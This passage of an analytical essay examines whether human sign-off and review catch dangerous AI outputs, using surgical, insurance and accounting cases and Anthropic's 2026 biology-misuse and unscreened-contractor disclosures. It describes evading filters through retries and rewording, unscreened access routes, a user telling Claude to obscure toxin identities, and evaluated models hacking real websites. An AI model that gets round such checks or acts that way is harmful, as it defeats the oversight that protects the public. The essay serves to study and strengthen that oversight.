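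The power to enforce a decision is harder to copy. US agencies can make scientists follow the rules because many laboratories depend on federal grants, but the agencies have only weak control over private research. Most users of AI models have no grant to lose and, like the platform's operator in the chikungunya case, can switch to another model if one company bans them.

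## Does having to sign make reviewers more careful?

Having to sign probably does not make reviewers more careful by itself. No known experiment has compared reviewers of dangerous AI outputs who had to sign with reviewers who did not, so the evidence comes from tax forms, operating theatres, insurance claims and company accounts. In those settings people usually signed or ticked the box, but whether they also checked more carefully seems to have depended on training, time and how easily they could say no.

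Requiring a signature could make reviewers more honest, more thorough or easier to hold accountable, and it could do any one of these without the others. Suppose a biologist has to sign before a chatbot releases a flagged answer about a toxin. She might be less willing to claim falsely that she opened the attached file, or she might be more likely to open it. If someone is later poisoned, investigators would know whom to question.

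### Do people tell the truth more when they sign?

The best-known evidence that signing makes people more honest has been discredited. In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people were more truthful if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In two laboratory studies, participants who signed first exaggerated their scores on a paid task less often. In a third study, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed first appeared to have driven about 2,400 more miles, which suggested they were more honest, because drivers have a financial reason to understate their mileage. Governments around the world tried to use the finding.

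Bazerman and two new colleagues later could not reproduce the effect, so they invited the other four original authors to repeat one of the laboratory studies with them. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments with 5,794 people in total. None showed that signing first reduced cheating. The direct repeat had 1,235 participants, compared with 101 in the original.

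They also published the insurance data, in which the two groups' odometer readings differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog about research methods, found a much worse problem than a failure to assign customers at random. The miles driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000, with none above that, whereas real drivers cluster around a middle value. Thousands of customers had also supposedly written down their mileage by hand without rounding it. Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data but could not tell who. The journal retracted the paper that year (Retraction Watch, *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted*). In 2023 Data Colada published evidence of fraud in one of the laboratory studies too.

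All of this concerns where people sign. For a reviewer, it matters more whether signing is better than not signing, and there is little evidence on that. Kristal and colleagues knew of two comparisons between signing at the bottom and not signing at all. Neither found a difference, but one came from the retracted paper, and the researchers thought two comparisons were too few to settle the question.

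Later research on oaths is more encouraging. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* describes an experiment in which 21,506 people earned money on a task and then reported their income for a simulated tax. Without an oath, 31.3% misreported their income, compared with 18.5% under the most effective of 21 oaths. The wording mattered a lot, since only ten of the oaths had a clear effect, and the best one named exactly what the person had to report honestly. Oaths also worked better when taken just before reporting than before the task. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which covers another set of experiments, found only a small benefit overall, and in one experiment the oath increased dishonesty.

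If these results carry over, the biologist's form should say "I read the whole conversation and opened every attached file", and she should sign it straight after doing so. A general statement such as "I approve this output" makes it easier for her to persuade herself that a quick look was enough. But the people in these experiments knew the true answer and had a reason to lie about it, so the results don't show whether signing prevents honest mistakes, such as taking a toxin for a harmless protein.

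### Do they check more closely?

Surgery offers better evidence about checking. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, and the team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm, for example, who the patient is, which operation is planned and whether the patient has had antibiotics. The check is spoken rather than signed, but hospitals usually require someone to record that it took place.

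Two large studies of surgical checklists had very different results. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed patients in eight hospitals that had agreed to try a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied nearly every hospital in the province after its government decided to publish how often each one used a checklist.

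| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after, not randomised | Before and after, not randomised |
| Size | 7,688 patients in eight hospitals in eight countries | 215,711 operations in 101 hospitals |
| How the checklist arrived | A local leader, management support, training and a visit from the researchers | Public reporting of compliance; no formal team training required |
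| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | Went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | Went from 3.86% to 3.82%, which could be chance |

The studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Half of the hospitals in the first study were in low- or middle-income countries, where deaths fell most. The fairest comparison with Ontario is the study's four hospitals in high-income countries, where the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that, like Ontario's, could have been chance. The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it is very unlikely that the checklist halved deaths there, but it may have had a modest benefit.

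Where the checklist worked, it seems to have changed what staff did. In the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. To achieve this, three of the hospitals had to start giving the antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward. The staff also knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful for a while.

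#### How a required check becomes a tick

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Later research in one large Canadian teaching hospital suggests that such figures can be unreliable. For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues watched 51 operations between 2017 and 2019 and asked nurses how they filled in the compliance form. The nurses often ticked every box in advance, sometimes before the patient was asleep. They agreed that "we never do debriefs" (discussions at the end of an operation), but they always ticked the debrief boxes.

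The hospital had made "yes" the easiest answer, even when the check hadn't happened. If a nurse left a box empty, the form could come back as an error weeks later, when she no longer remembered the operation. The form highlighted "yes" in red, and many nurses believed they could not finish a patient's chart if they answered "no". Surgeons usually led the check, but nurses had to vouch for it, and some surgeons were rude to nurses who questioned them. The nurses who signed therefore couldn't make the check happen and had no comfortable way to report that it hadn't.

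Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the records of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with video of the same operations. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the researchers counted only 47% on video. They counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so they would have missed silent checks. But silent checks don't serve one of the checklist's purposes, which is to make people talk to each other.

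Patients do seem to fare better when teams complete the whole list. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* cites a Dutch study in which the odds of death fell by 56% when the checklist was completed but did not fall when it was incomplete. The checklist probably didn't cause all of that difference, because teams are more likely to skip items in a desperate emergency. A research report from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) also links better results to teams that always stopped at the three points. It associates better use of the checklist with teamwork and surgeons' support for it.

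An AI company could easily repeat Ontario's mistake by reporting that people reviewed 100% of escalated cases when it has only counted forms. To find out whether the reviewers read the conversations, it would need something like the Copenhagen video, such as a log of which files each reviewer opened and for how long.

### Approving 50 cases at a time

The US health insurer Cigna had licensed doctors approve its refusals to pay certain claims. Its software, PxDx, compared the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match, a company doctor could reject the claim without opening the patient's file, according to a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." According to the summary in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, doctors rejected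 more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to pay for routine screenings faster. It said the software automatically approves claims when the diagnosis codes are correct. In court, it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the company as saying that only "a small subset" of services goes through PxDx.

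Cigna may be right that many of the refusals were correct, since a simple rule can spot a mismatched code without a doctor. But in that case the doctor's approval added only the appearance of medical judgment. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports an allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. Over 160 working hours, that would be less than ten seconds per claim, even if the director did nothing else.

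The approvals did have legal consequences. In March 2025 a federal judge let parts of a proposed class action proceed, partly because Cigna's own rules called for a doctor to assess whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News. The patients still have a lot to prove, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that insurers sometimes deny that an algorithm handled a particular claim, which can be difficult to disprove. By August 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the court filing *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026).

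### Does it help if someone can be blamed later?

The best-known test of personal responsibility comes from company accounts. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to certify that they have reviewed its financial reports and that, as far as they know, the reports are accurate. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

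In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Act, companies relied less on accounting estimates to flatter their profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions are harder to punish because the accounts can still be accurate. The Act also brought in stricter audits and a new regulator, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the signatures.

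Investors' reactions are no clearer. In the summer of 2002, the US securities regulator ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that share prices barely responded. Hirtle (2006) found a positive response for banks, whose accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to judge. Share prices can show whether investors learned something from the certifications, but not whether executives checked the accounts more carefully.

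A signature also does not guarantee that the signer will be held responsible. Prosecutors used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act against Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, after an accounting fraud there. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. An executive who approved an AI model based on a misleading test report could use the same defence.

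In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to someone well informed whose views they don't know. If they know what that person wants to hear, they tend to say it, and if they learn only after deciding that they must justify the decision, they mostly defend it. A reviewer who expects questions only after a disaster may take little extra care, because disasters are so rare. She would probably be more careful if a colleague picked five of her decisions every month and asked her to explain them.

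### What if software has already judged the case?

Reviewers of AI outputs usually see a case because software has flagged it, often with a score or a summary. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated result even when other available information contradicts it, or to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether errors in a language model's advice mislead doctors. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had taken a course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the model's advice. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who received correct advice. Training and professional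 expertise therefore did not fully protect them from the errors. The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

People are also less likely to find an error if finding it makes more work for them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct each error they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report errors. Paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors.

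In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant whose answers the researchers secretly controlled. Compared with people working alone, participants scored about 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Rewards and immediate feedback helped, but participants still did better when the assistant was right than when it was wrong.

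The same problem could affect the biologist with the toxin question. If the software's summary describes the answer as routine protein chemistry, she may not open the file that shows otherwise. If she has to write a long report to block something but can approve it with one click, she has another reason to accept the summary. When eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms, as in the example at the start, she may also learn to dismiss the software's warnings and approve the answers it flags.

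Responsibility seems to reduce automation bias somewhat. In a flight-simulator experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer automation-bias errors than students who didn't expect to justify anything. This is probably the closest evidence in favour of sign-off, although the students expected an interview soon afterwards and did not simply sign a form.

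### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most of them rely on people for oversight that people do badly. His more serious objection is that a government can use the presence of a human reviewer to justify an algorithm it should never have adopted, and that when the algorithm fails, the blame can fall on a junior employee who had little chance of catching the mistake.

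Green doesn't conclude that the machine should decide alone. He wants any agency that proposes to use an algorithm to show first that the algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

People sometimes do catch a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault made a program show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Unlike many reviewers, they had other information about the families and the freedom to act on it.

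Other researchers accept much of Green's criticism but are less suspicious of oversight and would repair it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the situation, control over their own attention and conduct, and the right intentions. The Cigna doctors had the power to refuse to reject a claim, but 1.2 seconds was too little time to understand it.

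Green's argument applies well to AI companies that, like OpenAI, cite human review as a safeguard without publishing how well it works. His remedy is harder to apply when the alternative to imperfect human review is a filter alone. A reviewer who catches only a third of the filter's mistakes is still useful, as long as the company doesn't loosen the filter because it assumes she will catch them all.

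### Would a second reviewer help?

The two-person rule in the EU's AI Act applies when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait. Two people must separately verify and confirm the match, and both must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This exception is large because police and border guards are among the most likely users of such systems. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

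Suppose each of two reviewers would wrongly approve 10% of dangerous outputs and wrongly refuse 10% of harmless ones. If both have to approve and their mistakes are independent, they will let through only 1% of dangerous outputs. But they will also refuse 19% of harmless ones, turning away nearly twice as many legitimate researchers as a single reviewer would.

Independence is hard to achieve. If both reviewers read the same misleading summary, they may make the same mistake, and the second check adds little. Another flight-simulator study, *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction from the computer. The crews worked together, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who cannot see each other's decisions. It suggests that having people check separately,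 as the EU rule requires, matters more than having two of them.

### When does sign-off improve results?

Results were better where people had to stop work to do the check, could refuse without being punished, had been trained, and expected someone to examine how they had decided, not just whether they had filled in the form. No study tested all of these conditions together, and the evidence that the signature itself has a separate effect is weak throughout. Some of the cases are also more relevant to an AI company than others.

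| Case | How it resembles review of AI outputs | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty oaths | A reviewer may be tempted to claim a check that she skipped | Participants knew the truth, while a reviewer can be honestly wrong about a protein |
| Surgical checklists | Busy staff confirm set steps before something they cannot undo | The steps are simple, and no patient is trying to hide a hazard from the team |
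| Cigna's refusals | Software sorts a huge number of cases and a qualified person approves the result | A patient can see a wrong refusal and appeal |
| Certified accounts | A senior person vouches for work that many others did | It is closer to approving a whole model, and outside auditors examine the accounts every year |
| Automation-bias experiments | People judge a case after software has given its opinion | Errors were common in the tests, while dangerous outputs are rare |

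Cigna's system is the closest match for the daily work of reviewing flagged conversations, but the difference shown in the table makes the AI case worse. A patient who is wrongly refused treatment has good reason to complain, but when a reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous answer, the only outsider who knows is the user who wanted it. The company therefore has to look for these mistakes itself.

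## How often does review catch dangerous AI outputs?

A filter and a team of reviewers that both work fairly well could still miss about three in ten dangerous outputs. That estimate rests on assumed numbers, because a company usually can't count the dangerous outputs it misses. In 2026 Anthropic published two unusually detailed accounts of review in practice. One describes five biology projects its investigators examined, and the other describes a large amount of traffic the company had left unscreened for eleven months.

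### What the arithmetic predicts

Suppose a model produces a million outputs and ten of them are dangerous. A classifier flags 90% of the dangerous outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers recognise 80% of the dangerous cases they see. On average, the classifier flags nine dangerous outputs and about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers stop about seven of the nine and approve about two by mistake. They never see the tenth because the classifier misses it.

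Only 9 of the 1,009 flags are real, so precision is 0.9%. The general formula is:

precision = (*r* × *d*) ÷ (*r* × *d* + *f* × (1 − *d*))

Here *r* is recall (0.9 in the example), *f* is the false positive rate (0.001) and *d* is the share of all outputs that are dangerous (0.00001).

If the company cut the false positive rate to 0.01%, the classifier would flag only about 100 harmless outputs, and precision would rise to about 8%. Precision would rise by the same amount if the classifier stayed the same and the number of dangerous outputs grew from ten to 100. Higher reported precision could therefore mean that the classifier improved or that the company attracted more attackers.

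The share of dangerous outputs stopped is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. This calculation leaves out precision, which probably affects the result because reviewers who see one real case in 112 may stop expecting to find any. If they recognised only half of the dangerous cases they saw, they would stop four or five of the ten.

The 72% also assumes that the system holds every flagged output until a reviewer decides. Chatbot filters usually block flagged outputs before any review, and when they do, the software alone stops nine of the ten. The reviewers' skill then determines how many of the people behind those nine requests the company recognises as threats, and whether it bans them before they try again.

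Repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance of getting a dangerous answer. If the system has a 72% chance of stopping each dangerous request, independently of the others, someone who needs a single answer and makes three attempts has a 63% chance of getting it. Someone who needs five different answers has less than a 0.2% chance of getting them all with one attempt at each. Real attempts aren't independent, since wording that gets past a filter once may well do so again, so the person who needs five answers has a better chance than calculated here.

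The ten is the least certain number in the example. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The assessment gives reason to think some dangerous requests exist, but it doesn't show how many reach a commercial chatbot.

### Five biology projects on Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic described five research projects that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

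| Project | What the classifier did | What investigators added | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Blocked every exchange about the original request | The request came through a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers, some with military links | Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and governments; the operator returned within days and the research advanced |
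| Bird flu | Did not stop the work, all of which took place on Anthropic's weakest models | The research group probably had physical access to the virus; Claude's help was mostly clerical | Anthropic banned the account |
| Orthopoxviruses | Let the work through | The account served more than a dozen unrelated customers | Anthropic banned the account |
| Venom molecules | Let most of the work through, by design | The work belonged to a state-supported programme and could have produced paralysing agents as well as painkillers | Anthropic banned the account for breaking its regional rules |
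| Toxin redesign | Let most of the work through, by design | The researcher had told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports | Anthropic banned the account for breaking its regional rules |

The classifier clearly blocked the requested work in only one of the five cases. In three others, it let almost all of the work through. In two of those three, this happened because Anthropic had excluded most novel toxins from the classifier's scope.

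It is harder to tell whether review worked in the bird flu case. Anthropic credits its classifiers with confining the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which could not do expert-level biology. That is plausible, but the company doesn't describe the researcher trying a stronger model and being blocked, and the researcher may have chosen the weaker models because they are cheaper. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages about the project with those models. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists Sonnet 4 under its lighter protections and mentions real-time classifiers only among the heavier ones. The models' limited ability seems to have done more than any review to keep their help modest.

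In every case, the investigators added context, such as who was paying for the work or who else used the account. A reviewer who saw one answer at a time would have had none of this context. The 80% recognition rate used in the arithmetic is therefore realistic, if at all, only for people who can see the whole account.

Even with that context, Anthropic could not establish what the scientists intended. It points out that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research and would have misled a reviewer even if they had answered honestly.

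In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned both accounts because of where the users were, so the bans are also weak evidence that review catches dangerous outputs. A laboratory in a permitted country could have done the same work without breaking the location rule, and the classifier would have let most of it through.

Nobody can calculate a catch rate from these five cases, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples from the activity it had found, which leaves out any projects it missed. David Stiefel, who directs the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work on biological policy, wrote in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) that he was most encouraged that the company had detected and disrupted the misuse. He advised readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact. The cases do show that Anthropic's investigators can piece together a project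 from scattered activity. But the disruption didn't last in the chikungunya case, where the operator soon returned.

#### What a 30-day search found

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in states it regards as adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

A search like this could produce a catch rate because it selects users by who they are, whether or not the classifier flagged them. If ten of the 35 efforts had been worrying and the classifier had flagged four of those ten, its catch rate for that group would have been 40%. Anthropic does not say how many were worrying or how many of those it had already flagged.

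#### Does trusted access solve the problem?

Anthropic concluded that a filter alone cannot separate helpful from harmful requests in advanced biology, because it cannot reliably detect a user's intent. The company now thinks it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access, with filters still applied to the highest-risk content. It would need evidence about the user's account and institution, and would have to keep records of how people used the model.

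The five cases are good evidence that reviewers need this information, but weaker evidence that vetting would have kept these users out. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, and the venom and toxin projects had state support, so they would probably have passed a check that each laboratory was real. Reviewers could be stricter and check whom each laboratory works for, or exclude some countries altogether. Excluding countries would also shut out the ordinary civilian scientists behind most of the 35 efforts.

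### 133 million exchanges without a filter

Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers, so they could not block dangerous outputs there. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the gap in August, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details.

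The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers therefore had zero recall here, regardless of the recall Anthropic had measured for the classifiers elsewhere.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledges that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than only rating a fixed set of answers.

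#### What the later search found

To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Staff then read some of them.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
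| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. They also found a handful of conversations that were potentially dual-use. None of the 30 red-teaming transcripts showed clear misuse, but some of them may have been among that handful.

All 30 sampled transcripts from the red-teaming group were clean, so it is unlikely that more than about 9% of the group's 378 transcripts contained clear misuse. If 35 had, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them less than 5% of the time.

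The sample is much less informative about rare misuse. If five of the 378 transcripts had contained clear misuse, there was about a 66% chance that the sample included none of them. If only one had, that chance was 92%. Staff would have had to read 360 of the 378 to have a 95% chance of finding a single case. At ten minutes each, one person could have read the 348 they left out in about 58 hours, which seems little time to spend on a question about biological weapons.

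Misuse would also be hardest to recognise in red-teaming. The company pays these contractors to ask dangerous questions, so someone collecting the answers for their own use would look much like a colleague doing the job. A reader would have to notice subtler signs, such as a contractor returning to one topic after the exercise had moved on. Some of the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's staff would have been worth reading too, because staff could also misuse their access.

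The sample can't show anything about transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag. The model flagged about nine transcripts per million exchanges, so its threshold for flagging was probably high. That kept the list short enough for people to check, but a high threshold usually means missing more of the hazardous transcripts. Sonnet 5 might not have flagged a task that sounds routine but has its hazard hidden in an attached file, like those in the laboratory tests of classifiers.

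Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi is less reassured, arguing that someone stuck on one problem might need only a single exchange. The search is fairly good evidence that contractors did not openly misuse the models on a large scale, but it is poor evidence that no careful individual misused them.

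Anthropic's more worrying conclusion about its own oversight was that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi agrees that this should be the main concern, because an attacker who finds an unscreened route doesn't need to defeat the filter.

### Why the February report missed the gap

Anthropic's executives approved the February Risk Report while the gap was open. The report rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic supported that rating with a list of safeguards, including real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them. The contractors were in effect exempt too, but Anthropic had not vetted them.

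According to the August report, the earlier one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The people who assessed the safeguards did not have this route to the models on their list. Colleagues who criticise a draft can find its weak arguments, but they can easily miss a route it never mentions. The executives who signed could have read the earlier report carefully and still not known that the route was missing.

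METR's outside review of the February report covered the section on automated research, not the sections on weapons. Reviewers who rely on information from a company can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence, but they depend on the company to tell them which systems exist.

For the August report, Anthropic tried a check that did not have this limitation. It gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes and made three criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. Mythos 5 had a conflict of interest, as its review acknowledged, because it was assessing its own maker's account of its safety. The check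 was useful because of the model's access to internal records, which a human auditor could also be given.

Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. Few companies publicly correct a published safety rating, and Anthropic deserves some credit for doing so. But thezvi doubts that the labels have strict definitions, and without them it is hard to know how large the correction is. If "very low" had meant less than a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a given year, for example, readers could have asked which new evidence raised the estimate above 1%.

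### Why companies rarely know what they missed

Dangerous outputs are so rare that reviewers who read a random sample of unflagged answers will seldom find one. In the example at the start, the classifier misses one dangerous output and passes it along with about 999,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Random audits are still useful for finding common mistakes, such as a whole topic that the classifier ignores. To find rarer mistakes, a company would do better to review answers the classifier almost flagged, or accounts that give other reasons for concern.

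A reviewer who finds a questionable answer may not know whether to count it as a miss. Under Anthropic's policy, the classifier was right to pass the venom and toxin projects, so they would not lower its measured recall, but someone who thinks these projects were dangerous would count two failures. Experienced biology reviewers also disagree about the same project, so a company that wants to publish a miss rate has to say whose judgment it used.

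The catch rate can also depend on whether it counts messages or projects. The classifier caught every message in the original chikungunya request, but the company did not stop the project. The bird flu researcher's thousands of messages could count as one miss or as thousands. A catch rate for messages mainly measures how well the filter works, so a catch rate for projects is a better guide to whether the work went ahead.

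Sometimes the first sign of a failure comes from outside the review system. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to several models. One was Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without blocking classifiers for biology. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web, but the access had been open for several weeks by then. In another case, described by thezvi, models under evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

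Companies also have little incentive to look for failures. A company that searches hard will find more of them than one that doesn't, and it may appear less safe if it publishes them. The Next Web wrote in August that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

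### How could a company measure its catch rate?

The most direct way to measure this is to plant test cases. Experts write conversations that look dangerous but contain no usable information, and the company sends them through its system as if they came from ordinary users. Reviewers know that some cases are planted but not which ones. The company knows how many it planted, so it can calculate what share the classifier flagged, what share reached a reviewer, and what share the reviewer judged dangerous.

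Planted test cases should enter through every route to a model, including those for staff and contractors. The overall catch rate is roughly the share of dangerous traffic that the system screens, multiplied by the classifier's recall and the reviewers' recognition rate. If 5% of dangerous traffic escaped screening, the 72% catch rate in the example would fall to about 68%. If most attackers found and used the unscreened route, the rate could fall close to zero. One harmless test message sent through the contractors' platform in May 2025 would have shown that the system neither blocked nor logged it.

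About 100 planted cases would give a useful estimate of the catch rate. If the system caught 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 94%. With only 20 cases and 18 caught, it would run from about 70% to 97%, which is too wide to show whether an update had made the filter better or worse.

It also matters who writes the planted test cases, because people who built a filter tend to test it for the dangers they had in mind. thezvi notes that the UK AI Security Institute seems to find new jailbreaks far more effectively than Anthropic's other sources. That is a good reason to have outsiders write some of the cases, including some with routine-sounding requests.

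Planted cases make dangerous outputs seem more common than they are. If a company added 100 plants to the 1,009 flags in the example, about one flag in ten would look dangerous instead of one in 112. Reviewers would probably pay closer attention than usual, so the test would overstate their normal performance. Spreading the plants over a year would reduce this effect. Some companies might still prefer frequent plants, since regularly seeing dangerous-looking cases may keep reviewers more alert.

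Anthropic already has the material for one such test. It knows which contractor conversations came from red-teaming exercises, and many of those were attempts to get dangerous answers. If experts identified which of these conversations were about biological weapons without seeing Sonnet 5's results, the company could calculate what share the model had flagged. That share would be the recall of the search it relied on to conclude that little harm had been done.

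#### Blind second review

Planted cases show how well reviewers recognise dangers that somebody has already thought of. A second review of real cases can reveal other mistakes, as long as the second reviewer doesn't see the first reviewer's decision or the software's summary.

Suppose two reviewers separately read the same 500 conversations. One marks 20 as dangerous, the other marks 18, and 15 are on both lists. Together they find 23. If every mark is correct and the reviewers miss conversations independently, the best estimate of the total is 20 × 18 ÷ 15, or 24, so there is probably about one that both miss. The first reviewer finds 15 of the second's 18, which suggests that the first catches 83% of dangerous conversations, and the second finds 15 of the first's 20, which suggests 75%.

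The estimate will be too low if the reviewers share a blind spot. Two virologists might both overlook a dangerous chemical, and the calculation wouldn't account for it. Pairing reviewers from different fields would help, as would asking someone more senior to settle the eight conversations on which the two disagreed.

#### What published figures can hide

Some companies publish measured catch rates for parts of their systems. For example, OpenAI reports 94.8% recall for GPT-5.6 Sol's biology filters, but this covers only the software, not the people who may look at the account afterwards. Publishing an overall rate gives attackers little help because it doesn't show them which requests get through.

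Anthropic has measured how well a more complete process works, but for a different danger. It monitors the AI agents its staff use for signs that the models are deceiving people or undermining safety. One model flags suspicious activity, a second stage removes common false positives, and staff read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. thezvi reports that the first stage performed very well in tests. The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the true positives.

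In the example at the start, adding a similar second stage would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about five. If the stage also discarded half of the nine real cases, reviewers would see about ten flags in all. Precision would rise about fiftyfold, from 0.9% to about 45%, and the reviewers would have a queue short enough to read properly. But even if they still recognised 80% of the dangerous cases they saw, they would stop fewer than four of the original ten, down from seven. A company that published only its precision could report the improvement without disclosing this drop.
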